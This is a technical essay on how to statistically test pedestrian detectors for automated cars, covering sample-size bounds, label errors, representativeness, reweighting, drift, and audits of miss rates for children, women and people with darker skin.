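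Confirming a failure rate limit of 1% requires at least 299 recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it. The test requires more because Patel and Jung allow a smaller error probability there. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes and KITTI's has 45 drives, and both had to be divided between the two tasks. Testing on 67 nuScenes scenes could confirm a limit no lower than about 5.4%, even if every detection were correct. Each part had only 9 to 12 scenes with rain.

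Patel and Jung ran 240 comparisons, and the results depended on whether they counted frames or recordings. When they counted frames, 168 comparisons showed either that the detector met the limit or that it exceeded it. When they counted recordings, only 5 did, all of them on nuScenes and at a loose limit of 10%. The data thus could not establish whether the detector met the 1% limit under a new condition. Counting recordings discards some information from within each one, so the truth may lie between the two analyses, but the error probabilities in the frame count are not guaranteed to hold.

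### Reused test sets

The bound also assumes that the test images had no influence on the detector. Abrecht and colleagues describe several ways this assumption fails. Almost identical frames from one sequence can end up in both the training set and the test set, or both sets can show the same parts of a city. Even a test set on a locked server leaks information if developers submit one version after another and keep whichever scores best.

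Submitting many versions of a detector can raise the chance that at least one passes by luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 trials. If every version had its own fresh test set, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. On a single shared test set, the versions tend to pass or fail together, so the chance is between 5% and 64%.

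Dividing δ by the number of versions restores the original guarantee. Patel and Jung recommend the same correction for a safety argument that relies on several test results at once. For 20 versions, it raises the number of trials from about 3,000 to 6,000, which is feasible. But the correction works only if the developers chose the 20 versions before seeing any results. If they study the missed pedestrians and retrain the network until it finds them, the images have become training material, and no adjustment to δ corrects for that. According to Abrecht and colleagues, recent research suggests that reuse does not necessarily lead developers to pick the wrong model, although the model's score can still be unreliable. A reused benchmark may therefore remain useful for ranking detectors long after it stops being a reliable measure of their failure rates.

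### Wrong labels

Label errors limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. A test compares the detector's output with labels drawn by people or programs, which sometimes make mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 labelled "pedestrians" is really a poster or a badly placed box, a perfect detector will have a measured miss rate of 0.1%, and adding images with the same rate of label errors won't lower it. In a test of 3 million trials for a failure rate of 1 in a million, a single wrong label is enough to keep a perfect detector from scoring zero failures.

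Engineers can lower this floor with little work, because they need to recheck only the few cases that the test counted as misses. The opposite mistake, where the labellers overlooked a person, is harder to find, because the test records no miss if the detector overlooked that person too. Someone half hidden in a dark doorway is hard for both to spot, so the measured failure rate can be too low where the detector is weakest. Finding such people requires searching all the images again.

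The uncertainty can be large. In the lidar study, with one threshold, the detector produced 1,536 boxes on KITTI that counted as wrong, lay within the camera's view and had almost no overlap with any labelled car. Some may have been real cars that the labellers missed, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many.

### Reducing the number with other evidence

Testing redundant parts separately, as in the three-sensor example, saves trials only to the extent that the parts fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks do so on simple image-classification tasks, using networks that differed in training data, design and starting weights. The correlation between their errors was still close to 0.6. At that correlation, two networks that each fail on 1% of images fail together on about 0.6%, 60 times as often as if their failures were independent.

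A more general reply is that engineers know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious version that needs only a partial prior. An assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement, which places all the remaining doubt just above the limit α. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least:

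θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − α)ⁿ]

Take a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a goal 100 times stricter. An assessor who is already 90% confident in the goal reaches 95% confidence in the limit after about 755 trials, a quarter of what the zero-failure bound requires. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs about 5,190, well above the bound. Zhao and colleagues obtain the same proportions in their own example, which counts miles driven: 69 million with the strong prior, 275 million by the classical method and 476 million with the weak prior. (The classical and Bayesian kinds of "95% confidence" also differ in meaning. The first limits how often a bad system would pass, and the second is a probability that this system is good.)

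The saving depends on the reasons for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the design of a machine-learning system correct in this way, so prior evidence is weakest for a neural pedestrian detector. A single accident can also eliminate the saving. In an example with one fatal accident, the cautious method with the strong prior required 3.9 billion miles, more than three times as many as with a standard prior that favours no failure rate over another.

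Bayesian methods do not remove the need for independent trials either. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for an assessor's doubt that the tests are independent. In their example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it meets the SIL 4 limit of 1 in 10,000. Failure-free tests raise the assessor's confidence at first, but after enough of them it begins to fall. An assessor would also see a very long run of successes if the tests were too easy or the procedure for checking results missed failures.

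Incomplete failure logs can also lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the logs cautiously. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which studies logs that show when a system failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, object to using a single failure rate, as most of these calculations do. A camera system is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, so they divide the operating conditions into situations and make a separate Bayesian estimate for each, assuming that the failure rate within a situation is roughly constant. When they applied the method to a detector from the YOLO family, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data for people that a single pooled estimate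 had hidden. Separate estimates require more images, however. Even three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, make eight situations. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 in every situation requires about 3,000 independent trials without a miss in each, or 24,000 in all.

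## Whether the test images represent the road

A test set can be large and still give the wrong miss rate, because darkness, rain or crowds may occur in it more or less often than on the road. The bounds on sample size hold only for a random sample of the pedestrians the car will meet, and public driving datasets are not random samples.

### Random samples and chosen routes

A random sample is chosen from a population by chance alone. For a pedestrian detector, the population is every image of a pedestrian that the car's camera will take within the ODD. A large random sample of those images would include night scenes, wet roads, low umbrellas and conditions that nobody had thought to list, all in about the same proportions as the population.

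Engineers cannot draw such a sample directly, because most of the images do not exist yet. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a substitute from medicine. A hospital can collect every X-ray it takes in one year and treat the collection as a random sample, provided that its X-rays change little from year to year. Results from that sample apply only to that hospital, and extending them to nearby hospitals requires also assuming that their X-rays are similar. A carmaker could similarly save images at random moments from cars that customers already drive, but the sample would represent only those drivers, places and years.

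*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) notes that small teams record most driving datasets, mainly for the purpose of making a dataset. The older Caltech dataset, according to the same paper, consists of ten hours of video from one vehicle in Los Angeles. This is closer to a convenience sample, which takes whatever is easy to collect. EuroCity Persons is closer to a quota sample, in which the collectors choose the groups to include and fill each one without random selection. People chose its cities, routes and hours, though not individual images within a drive. The share of night scenes therefore reflects the recording schedule, which may not match how often cars meet pedestrians in the dark.

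Goldman and Tsotsos give four conditions under which a quota sample produces reliable estimates. For driving scenes, the grouping variables must account for a scene's chance of being recorded, and selection within each group must be close to random. The true size of each group must be known from a reliable outside source. Finally, unrecorded scenes must resemble recorded ones, which is false if the team doesn't record during snowstorms.

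### Reweighting the score

Suppose that a detector misses 4% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. In a test set with 90% daytime pedestrians, the overall miss rate is:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%

On streets where only 60% of encounters with pedestrians happen by day, the same detector has a much higher miss rate:

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 20% = 10.4%

Engineers can correct the test result by post-stratification, which weights each group to match its share of pedestrians on the road. Suppose the detector misses 360 of the 9,000 daytime pedestrians in the test set and 200 of the 1,000 night-time pedestrians. If 60% of pedestrians on the road appear by day and 40% at night, each daytime pedestrian gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each night-time pedestrian 0.4/0.1, or 4. The weighted number of misses is 240 + 800 = 1,040 out of 10,000, which gives the correct miss rate of 10.4%.

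The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends mostly on the 1,000 pedestrians at night. If all the trials are independent, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 3,400 pedestrians drawn at random from the road. Wiesbrock also warns that reweighting changes the statistical significance of a test.

The road proportions must also be accurate shares of encounters with pedestrians. Shares of driving time can be misleading because fewer people are out at night. In this example, overstating the daytime share by ten percentage points lowers the estimated miss rate by 1.6 points.

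Even with the right proportions, reweighting works only if the miss rate is uniform within each group, or if the test images within a group have the same mix of conditions as the road. Suppose the 20% miss rate at night combines 10% on lit streets and 40% on unlit ones, and two thirds of the night-time pedestrians in the test set are on lit streets. If only half of the night-time pedestrians the detector meets in real driving are on lit streets, the true miss rate is 25% at night and 12.4% overall, but reweighting by day and night still gives 10.4%. Engineers could fix this by splitting the night group into lit and unlit streets, if the labels record street lighting and someone knows what share of night-time pedestrians are on unlit streets.

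If the team had recorded no unlit streets, the measured miss rate at night would be 10% and the weighted total 6.4%, about half the true value. Reweighting could not correct this, because the test set would contain no images of unlit streets.

### Whether larger datasets can cure the problem

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets will never be large enough to measure a model's performance reliably unless they are random samples. Their argument comes from the theory of non-random sampling. Let N be the number of images in the population and n the number in the test set. Let c be the correlation, across the whole population, between an image's being in the test set and the model's handling it correctly. If the collectors tend to pick easy images, c is positive. For a single test set and a large population, their formula amounts to:

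error in the measured accuracy = c × √[(N − n)/n] × σ

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome for one image, which is at most 0.5. In a random sample, c differs from zero only by chance and is typically about 1/√N in size. The N then cancels, leaving the usual error of about σ/√n.

For other samples, Goldman and Tsotsos first look for a guaranteed limit on the error. If the test set contains less than half of the population, c² can be as large as n/(N − n), which gives an error of σ, or up to 50 percentage points, whatever the size of the test set. This limit describes the most misleading selection possible, so it shows only that mathematics alone cannot guarantee a good estimate.

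They then suppose that c is 0.1, which social scientists would consider small. If the test set contained half of all possible images, the typical error would be 5 percentage points, no better than from a random sample of 100 images. They conclude that getting within 5 points requires testing on at least half the population, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ images for a population of 10²⁰.

This step does not follow, because their own limit on c rules out a correlation of 0.1 for any test set containing less than about 1% of the population. For a billion images out of 10²⁰, c cannot exceed about 0.000003. In the day and night example, a test set of 10,000 images gives 5.6% where the true figure is 10.4%, so the error is 4.8 points, which is already within 5. In a population of 10²⁰ images, c is then only about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. With a million images and the same share of night scenes, c is ten times as large and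 the error is still 4.8 points.

Their main claim therefore holds without the requirement to test on half the population. More images from the same source do not reduce the error from biased selection. In the example, no number of additional images makes the uncorrected result more accurate than one from a random sample of about 40 pedestrians. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a real survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10. They also point out that nobody can calculate c from the test set itself, so a developer who has recorded mostly sunny days will see nothing wrong in the results.

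Their case against reweighting is less convincing. They argue that it needs a census or a high-quality random sample of images, which nobody has. But correcting for day and night needs only the share of encounters that happen at night, which engineers could estimate from traffic counts. Another of their conditions, that the recorded attributes fully account for an image's chance of entering the dataset, is much harder to meet. Reweighting can remove the part of the bias that comes from known conditions, but an unknown part remains.

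### Sampling from a model of the ODD

Wiesbrock proposes to build the proportions into the test from the start. The method uses an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the ODD and their attributes. Each attribute has a limited number of classes, such as strong, moderate, weak or no wind, so that every situation belongs to exactly one combination of classes. Engineers then state how often each class occurs and how the attributes depend on each other, for example that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. An algorithm turns these statements into a probability for every combination.

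To create a test, the engineers draw combinations at random according to their probabilities and find or generate images that match. They can also reweight the results of old tests if the old images include every combination with a non-negligible probability. The proportions matter because they change the measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With four cats for every three dogs, roughly the ratio in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%.

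The classes should be fine enough that the system is equally likely to fail in every case within a class. Reweighting requires the same uniformity, which Wiesbrock admits engineers can hardly achieve systematically. Wiesbrock still argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none, citing experiments in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) in which rough models of the distribution did better than an even selection of combinations. This does not always hold. If the engineers in the day and night example wrongly believed that 95% of encounters happen by day, their weighted result would be 4.8%, further from the true 10.4% than the unweighted 5.6%.

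The value of such a model therefore depends on where its probabilities come from. One source is official statistics, which Wiesbrock uses for the cats and dogs. Agencies record rainfall, but none counts how often people step off a kerb carrying an open umbrella. Another source is the customer, because Wiesbrock wants the model to serve as a requirements document that describes how the customer imagines the ODD. This opens the assumptions to audit, but a test drawn from the model then represents the customer's beliefs, which may be wrong. Engineers can also derive the probabilities from labelled training data. If they then use the model to judge a test set from the same recordings, the model and the test set will share the same bias, and the comparison will not reveal it. Wiesbrock recommends checking the model against independent statistics, which helps with all three sources where such statistics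 exist.

Wiesbrock develops the method for automatic trains, which mainly need to monitor the space along the track. A city street is harder to describe. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list all the relevant properties of an ODD, since the possible combinations of colour, texture and lighting are almost endless. They suggest using the ODD description to plan where and when to record, and relying on real recordings to capture details that nobody specified. Engineers could combine the two approaches by fixing the proportions of a few conditions with known frequencies, such as darkness and rain, and choosing the places and moments at random within each condition.

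Wiesbrock also recommends computer simulation, because labelling enough real images takes a long time. Simulated images can include the right share of rainy nights and still differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network. Abrecht and colleagues call such a difference between development data and data in use a domain mismatch. A new camera or different image processing can also cause one.

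### Covering combinations of conditions

Another way to choose test images is to include every important combination of conditions at least once. Ten conditions, such as weather, time of day and type of road, have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations if each condition has three possible values. A thousand images, each with a different combination, would cover less than 2% of them.

Engineers therefore often check only smaller combinations of conditions. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses a measure called k-projection coverage, which checks whether a dataset contains every combination of values for every set of k conditions. For k = 2, the ten conditions form 45 pairs with nine combinations of values each, or 405 combinations. One image covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. For k = 3, there are 3,240 combinations.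 A dataset that covers every pair may still contain no image of a particular set of three conditions, such as rain at dusk on an unlit road.

Engineers can also use the measure to identify images to add. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They advise engineers to filter such combinations by how likely they are in real life and how hard the images are to obtain.

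A test set built for coverage is not representative, because rare combinations make up a far larger share of it than of encounters on the road. If it contained equal numbers of pedestrians by day and at night, the detector from the earlier example would have a miss rate of 12%, which is higher than its miss rate on streets where 60% of encounters happen by day. Sahu and Carlan accept such distortions because they want to find defects. They regard new test images as good if measured performance drops at first, since the drop reveals situations that the system handles badly. A miss rate from images that engineers selected for their difficulty cannot be used as an estimate of the miss rate on the road. Reweighting could in principle make a coverage set representative, but the estimate would be very imprecise if the set had only one or two images of a common combination.

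### Tests on other datasets

Researchers can check how much a detector depends on one dataset by testing it on images from another. Hasan and colleagues did this with detectors trained on Caltech and on CityPersons. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, so the test images are the same in both columns:

| Detector | Trained on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech |
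|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 36.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 40.8 |

On Caltech's own test images, the Caltech-trained Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of only 6.2%. The ranking of the detectors also changed. Faster R-CNN had almost twice the error of BGCNet when both were trained on CityPersons, but slightly less error when both were trained on Caltech. Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned specialised pedestrian detectors, such as BGCNet and CSP, too closely to the popular benchmarks. They also blame the Caltech images, which show only about one person per three frames. Training on the larger and more varied EuroCity Persons removed the gap for Cascade R-CNN, which then had a miss rate of 10.9% on CityPersons.

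Recent experiments show that detectors still score much lower on datasets they weren't trained on. The experiments mostly report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false boxes. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv7 on 6,000 images from KITTI. It scored 88.0 for pedestrians on KITTI's test images and 11.1 on those of BDD100K, a varied American driving dataset. A detector trained on 6,000 BDD100K images scored 67.3 on the same BDD100K test images. The drop is probably larger than it would be in practice, because these detectors started from random weights and developers normally start from a network already trained on other images. Lidar detectors also scored lower on a dataset they weren't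 trained on. On KITTI, one trained on KITTI scored 48.0, and one trained on the German dataset A2D2 scored 21.7.

A large training dataset does not by itself prevent such failures. *Descriptor* (2026) compares datasets for detecting pedestrians in infrared images and finds that models trained on LLVIP do poorly on the other datasets, even though LLVIP is far larger than most of them.

Part of a drop in performance between datasets can come from labelling rules, since one dataset may call a "rider" what another calls a "person". Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, tested for this on four datasets. They found sharp drops even when they scored only the types of object that both datasets label, and accepting labels with a similar meaning recovered only a small part of the loss. The images therefore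 seem to matter more than the labels. The researchers also asked 78 people whether pairs of images came from the same dataset, and 84% of the answers were correct. Since people can usually recognise a dataset's style, a neural network can probably learn to depend on it.

Large pretrained vision models have reduced the problem. These models learn general visual features from a huge collection of images before being trained to detect particular objects. *DINOv3* (2025) presents one and adds a small detector to it without changing the model's weights. The combination's lead over earlier detectors was particularly clear on COCO-O, a test set with natural changes in the appearance and surroundings of objects.

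Two studies from 2026 used models of this family on a benchmark for weather and darkness, with labelled training images only from clear days. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VFM4SDG*, used DINOv3 to guide a detector called Co-DETR, and *GIFT* (2026) builds a detector on the older DINOv2. The first two columns of results below are for people only, and the third is an average over seven types of road user and vehicle:

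| Condition | Co-DETR, people | Co-DETR with DINOv3, people | *GIFT*, all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 72.8 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| Clear night | 61.6 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Fog by day | 48.5 | 49.7 | 58.3 |
| Rain at dusk | 38.7 | 47.3 | 65.9 |
| Rain at night | 14.7 | 22.6 | 49.9 |

*GIFT* reports a large gain over older methods, but every detector in its comparison still did much worse at night than by day. An ordinary Faster R-CNN, for example, scored 56.2 on clear days and 14.2 on rainy nights. A test on clear days would therefore overstate how well all the detectors perform at night.

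The figures for rain and fog are less certain than those for clear nights. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports that the benchmark's creators rendered the rainy images from BDD100K photographs and that some of the fog is also artificial. The clear day and night images are real photographs. The paper tested a different remedy on these, training a detector with unlabeled night images. With a large pretrained model as its teacher, the detector scored 9.2 points higher at night than an earlier method. This remedy helps when developers know which condition their data lacks and can record images of it.

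Zhang and colleagues also applied increasingly strong artificial weather effects to 2,000 test images. As the effects grew stronger, Co-DETR missed more objects, while its false positives stayed low and in most cases decreased. A developer who tracked only false positives would therefore not notice the problem. The detector gave real objects lower confidence scores, so a threshold that engineers chose on daytime images may be too strict at night.

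A second dataset is usually another convenience sample, so a good score on it does not measure the miss rate on the road either. A good score does show that the detector works with more than one team's camera and routes, and the test requires no new recordings.

### Changes over time

A test set that represents the road when engineers record it may no longer do so later, because conditions change, sometimes with the seasons. Suppose that in the earlier example, 75% of encounters happen in daylight in summer but only 45% in winter. The same detector then misses 8% of pedestrians in summer and 12.8% in winter. A test set recorded in one summer would not show the higher winter rate, even if the team had chosen every moment at random.

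Other changes do not reverse. Abrecht and colleagues mention new fashions, new technology and ageing sensors, with electric scooters as an example. The planners of many existing datasets did not foresee scooters, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. CityPersons and EuroCity Persons appeared in 2017 and 2018, before e-scooters became common in most European cities. Even if the detector draws an accurate box around the rider, the car could predict the rider's path badly. At 20 km/h, a scooter covers about 5.6 m in a second, roughly four times as far as a person walking. Reweighting the old images cannot help, because they contain few riders or none.

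ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems during operation, both to check earlier estimates of risk and to find new hazards. Missed pedestrians are hard to monitor because the detector does not report them. If the car saves images only when the detector's confidence is low or the driver brakes hard, the new images will again be a biased sample. Saving some images at random moments and having people label them would reveal misses that triggered neither condition, and would show how the proportions of different situations on the road have changed.

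## Groups of pedestrians whose misses the average hides

Suppose that 2% of the pedestrians a car meets use wheelchairs. The detector misses half of them, and 4% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is:

0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.92%

If engineers retrained the detector until it found wheelchair users as reliably as other people, the miss rate would fall to 4%, an improvement of less than one point. For any group that makes up a share s of all pedestrians:

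effect on the overall miss rate = s × (miss rate in the group − miss rate outside it)

Even a detector that missed every wheelchair user would have an overall miss rate of only 5.92%. Feifel and colleagues repeated their training runs and found that chance alone could lower the miss rate by almost as much as missing every wheelchair user would raise it.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from image classification. A widely used network recognised a person in 94.4% of about 202,600 celebrity portraits. Women wearing hats appeared in only 1.5% of the portraits, and the network got 69% of those wrong. It probably classified the hat as the main object, since its most common wrong answer was "artifact".

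### Misses that recur for the same people

Systematic errors are worse than the same number of scattered errors because they repeatedly put the same people at risk. Given one image from each of 100 road crossings by the same person, the detector in the example misses a wheelchair user in about 50 images and anyone else in about four. If the same total number of misses were spread evenly, each person would be missed in about five. Every car with the same software has the same weakness, so a wheelchair user cannot expect the next car to do better.

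The weakness can also last through a whole encounter. A 50% miss rate for wheelchair users could mean that the detector finds everyone in a manual wheelchair and nobody in a powered one. A car would then miss a person in a powered wheelchair in every frame. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* similarly argues that, because successive scenes on real streets are continuous, a network that is weak for some feature in one scene will probably be weak for it in later ones.

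Systematic weaknesses do have one advantage over scattered errors, which is that engineers who know about them can collect suitable training images.

### Audits by age, sex and skin tone

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, labelled the people in an older set of street photographs by apparent age and sex, and compared how often 33 detection methods missed each group. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Across all 33 methods, the miss rate was about 4 percentage points higher for children than for adults. It was about 1 point higher for women than for men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

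Only about 41 of the 589 labelled people (7%) were children. Brandão's significance test treated each method as one observation, so it showed that the methods tended to do worse on these children but could not show how they would do on other children. Only two of the methods were deep neural networks.

In the same year, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, compared people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K. They used only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because labellers disagreed too often about smaller ones. That left 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin in the validation images. The table shows average precision for eight detectors, at two levels of required overlap between the detected box and the label:

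| Required IoU | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |

The detectors thus found both groups about equally well, but their boxes fitted people with darker skin less closely. When partly hidden people were left out of the comparison, the gap at the stricter overlap was about as large. Wilson and colleagues found a similar gap in daytime images alone. At night, one detector did better on people with darker skin, but there were only 15 of them.

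Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small. They calculated that confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin, all large enough in the image to label. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, carried out a much larger audit with eight detectors. They took images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K and labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children by hand. For skin tone they used 3,513 people from BDD100K, of whom 789 had darker skin. A detection needed an IoU above 0.5. The table gives miss rates in per cent; the first four detectors find many kinds of object, and the others specialise in pedestrians:

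| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points on average. Faster R-CNN missed children five times as often. Its overall miss rate was still about 5.9%, because children made up only 2.9% of the people with age labels. If it found children as reliably as adults, that rate would fall only to 5.2%.

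Women and men had almost the same average miss rate by day, 17.3% and 17.2%. At night the rates rose to 36.6% for women and 33.2% for men, and the gap was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. Darkness raised the miss rate for children from 41% to 63%, and for adults from 19% to 38%.

The audits' results are consistent for children but differ for skin tone. Li and colleagues found an average difference of only 0.4 points between lighter and darker skin, and three of the general detectors missed people with *lighter* skin significantly more often. These results differ less from Wilson and colleagues' than they seem to, because Li and colleagues counted a detection at an IoU of 0.5, and Wilson and colleagues also found almost no gap at that threshold. A loosely fitting box that meets this threshold may still be enough to make a car brake, but it can distort the estimate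 of the person's distance.

Some public accounts give a larger figure. The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems*, which covers an earlier version of Li and colleagues' study, reports that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for people with lighter skin, but the later version does not support that figure. The evidence of a skin-tone gap is stronger for face detection, a related task. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) found notably lower detection rates for the faces of Black people, but a face detector probably depends much more on skin than a detector of whole, clothed figures does.

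### Labelling people by attribute

An audit needs to know which pedestrians belong to which group, and most driving datasets don't record this.

The most direct way to find these groups is to label pedestrians by hand. In Li and colleagues' audit, two people independently judged each pedestrian's age and sex, and a third helped settle disagreements. Agreement between labellers was 0.80 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To reach that level, they labelled only the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out small and heavily hidden pedestrians.

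A simulator avoids the labelling, because the program already stores which figure it placed where. The Lamarr Institute's researchers modified CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to record such details for every pedestrian. They could also change one thing at a time. When they moved a pedestrian around an otherwise unchanged scene, a network's results got worse with distance, as expected, but also differed between positions at similar distances. However, a detector may have weaknesses on computer-generated people that it doesn't have on real ones, or the reverse.

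The third option is to label the pedestrians with another neural network. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, can score how well a text fits an image. Software cuts a pedestrian out of a street photograph, uses CLIP to compare the cutout with texts such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", and assigns the label that fits best.

In *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets*, Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate such labels are. CLIP identified sex correctly in 99% of celebrity portraits, but in only 71% of pedestrians from CARLA. On real street images, it was correct for 92% of 60 large cutouts from Cityscapes, but it chose correctly between "young" and "old" only 65% of the time. It was least accurate on trouser colour in CARLA, at 17%, apparently because it used the most prominent colour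 in the picture for both shirt and trousers.

Age labels were also poor in CARLA. Only 34% of the figures that CLIP labelled as children were children, and 89% of those it labelled as adults were adults. Errors like these can hide a real weakness. Suppose a detector misses 26% of children and 5% of adults, roughly like Faster R-CNN in the audit. With CLIP's labels, the measured miss rates would be:

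labelled as children: 0.34 × 26% + 0.66 × 5% = 12.1%

labelled as adults: 0.11 × 26% + 0.89 × 5% = 7.3%

A gap of 21 points would appear as one of less than 5. If the engineers know how accurate the labels are, they can calculate backwards. Let a be the share of "child" labels that are correct and b the share of "adult" labels that are correct. The formula that Gannamaneni and colleagues derive in the 2025 paper then gives:

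true miss rate for children = [b × (rate for "children") − (1 − a) × (rate for "adults")] / (a + b − 1)

With the figures above, this is (0.89 × 12.1% − 0.66 × 7.3%) / 0.23, which gives the original 26%. The small divisor also magnifies sampling error. If the measured rate for "children" is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is off by almost four. When the divisor is close to zero, the labels contain hardly any information about the attribute, so the method discards the result.

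The correction also assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss a child whether or not CLIP labelled the child correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. A dark or blurred figure, for example, is hard for both CLIP and the detector. They also estimated the accuracy of the labels from only 60 hand-checked examples per attribute. For women in hats, the correction raised the estimated error rate from 38% to 61%, much closer to the true rate of 69%. For beardless people in hats, however, the corrected rate was 69%, while the true rate was 51%.

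### Searching for weak groups and testing them

With labels, engineers can compute a miss rate for each group and for combinations such as children at night. Gannamaneni and colleagues used an existing search program, SliceLine, which ranks groups by both error rate and size. In most experiments, they kept only groups with an error rate at least 1.5 times the average, and they combined no more than two attributes.

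The next step is to check whether chance could explain a gap. Li and colleagues used a standard test for the difference between two proportions:

z = (m₁ − m₂) / √[m(1 − m)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of people, and m is the miss rate of both groups combined. If the true rates are equal, z lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For Faster R-CNN, the gap between children and adults gives z ≈ 21, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the formula assumes that each person is missed or detected independently of the others, which is not true of 20 children from one school class in a single photograph.

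A search across many groups will produce some false alarms. Nine attributes with two values each, singly and in pairs, make 162 groups. If the detector were equally good on all of them, a test at the 5% level would flag about eight. Engineers can correct for this as they would when testing many versions of one detector, by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Here, that raises the required z to about 3.6. They can also search for weak groups in one half of the data and test only those groups on the other half.

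Li and colleagues tested every comparison at the 5% significance level. This matters little for age, because 30 of their 32 combinations of detector and dataset showed a significant gap, and chance alone would produce one or two. Their result for women at night needs more caution because the gap is small and the six significant results came from detectors that processed the same images, which makes them weaker evidence than six separate studies would be.

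Very large datasets have the opposite problem. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, who grouped almost 195,000 pedestrians automatically by features such as pose, point out that even trivial gaps become statistically significant at that size. With two groups of 97,000 people, miss rates of 10% and 10.5% differ at a significance level of about 0.0003. They therefore also report an effect size, which does not grow with the sample:

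h = 2 × (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂)

h is less than 0.02 for 10% and 10.5%. It is about 0.07 for the average gap between women and men at night in Li and colleagues' audit, and about 0.6 for Faster R-CNN's gap between children and adults. Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat 0.6 and above as a high impact. h does not measure harm, so a gap with a small h may still matter if the misses happen close to the car.

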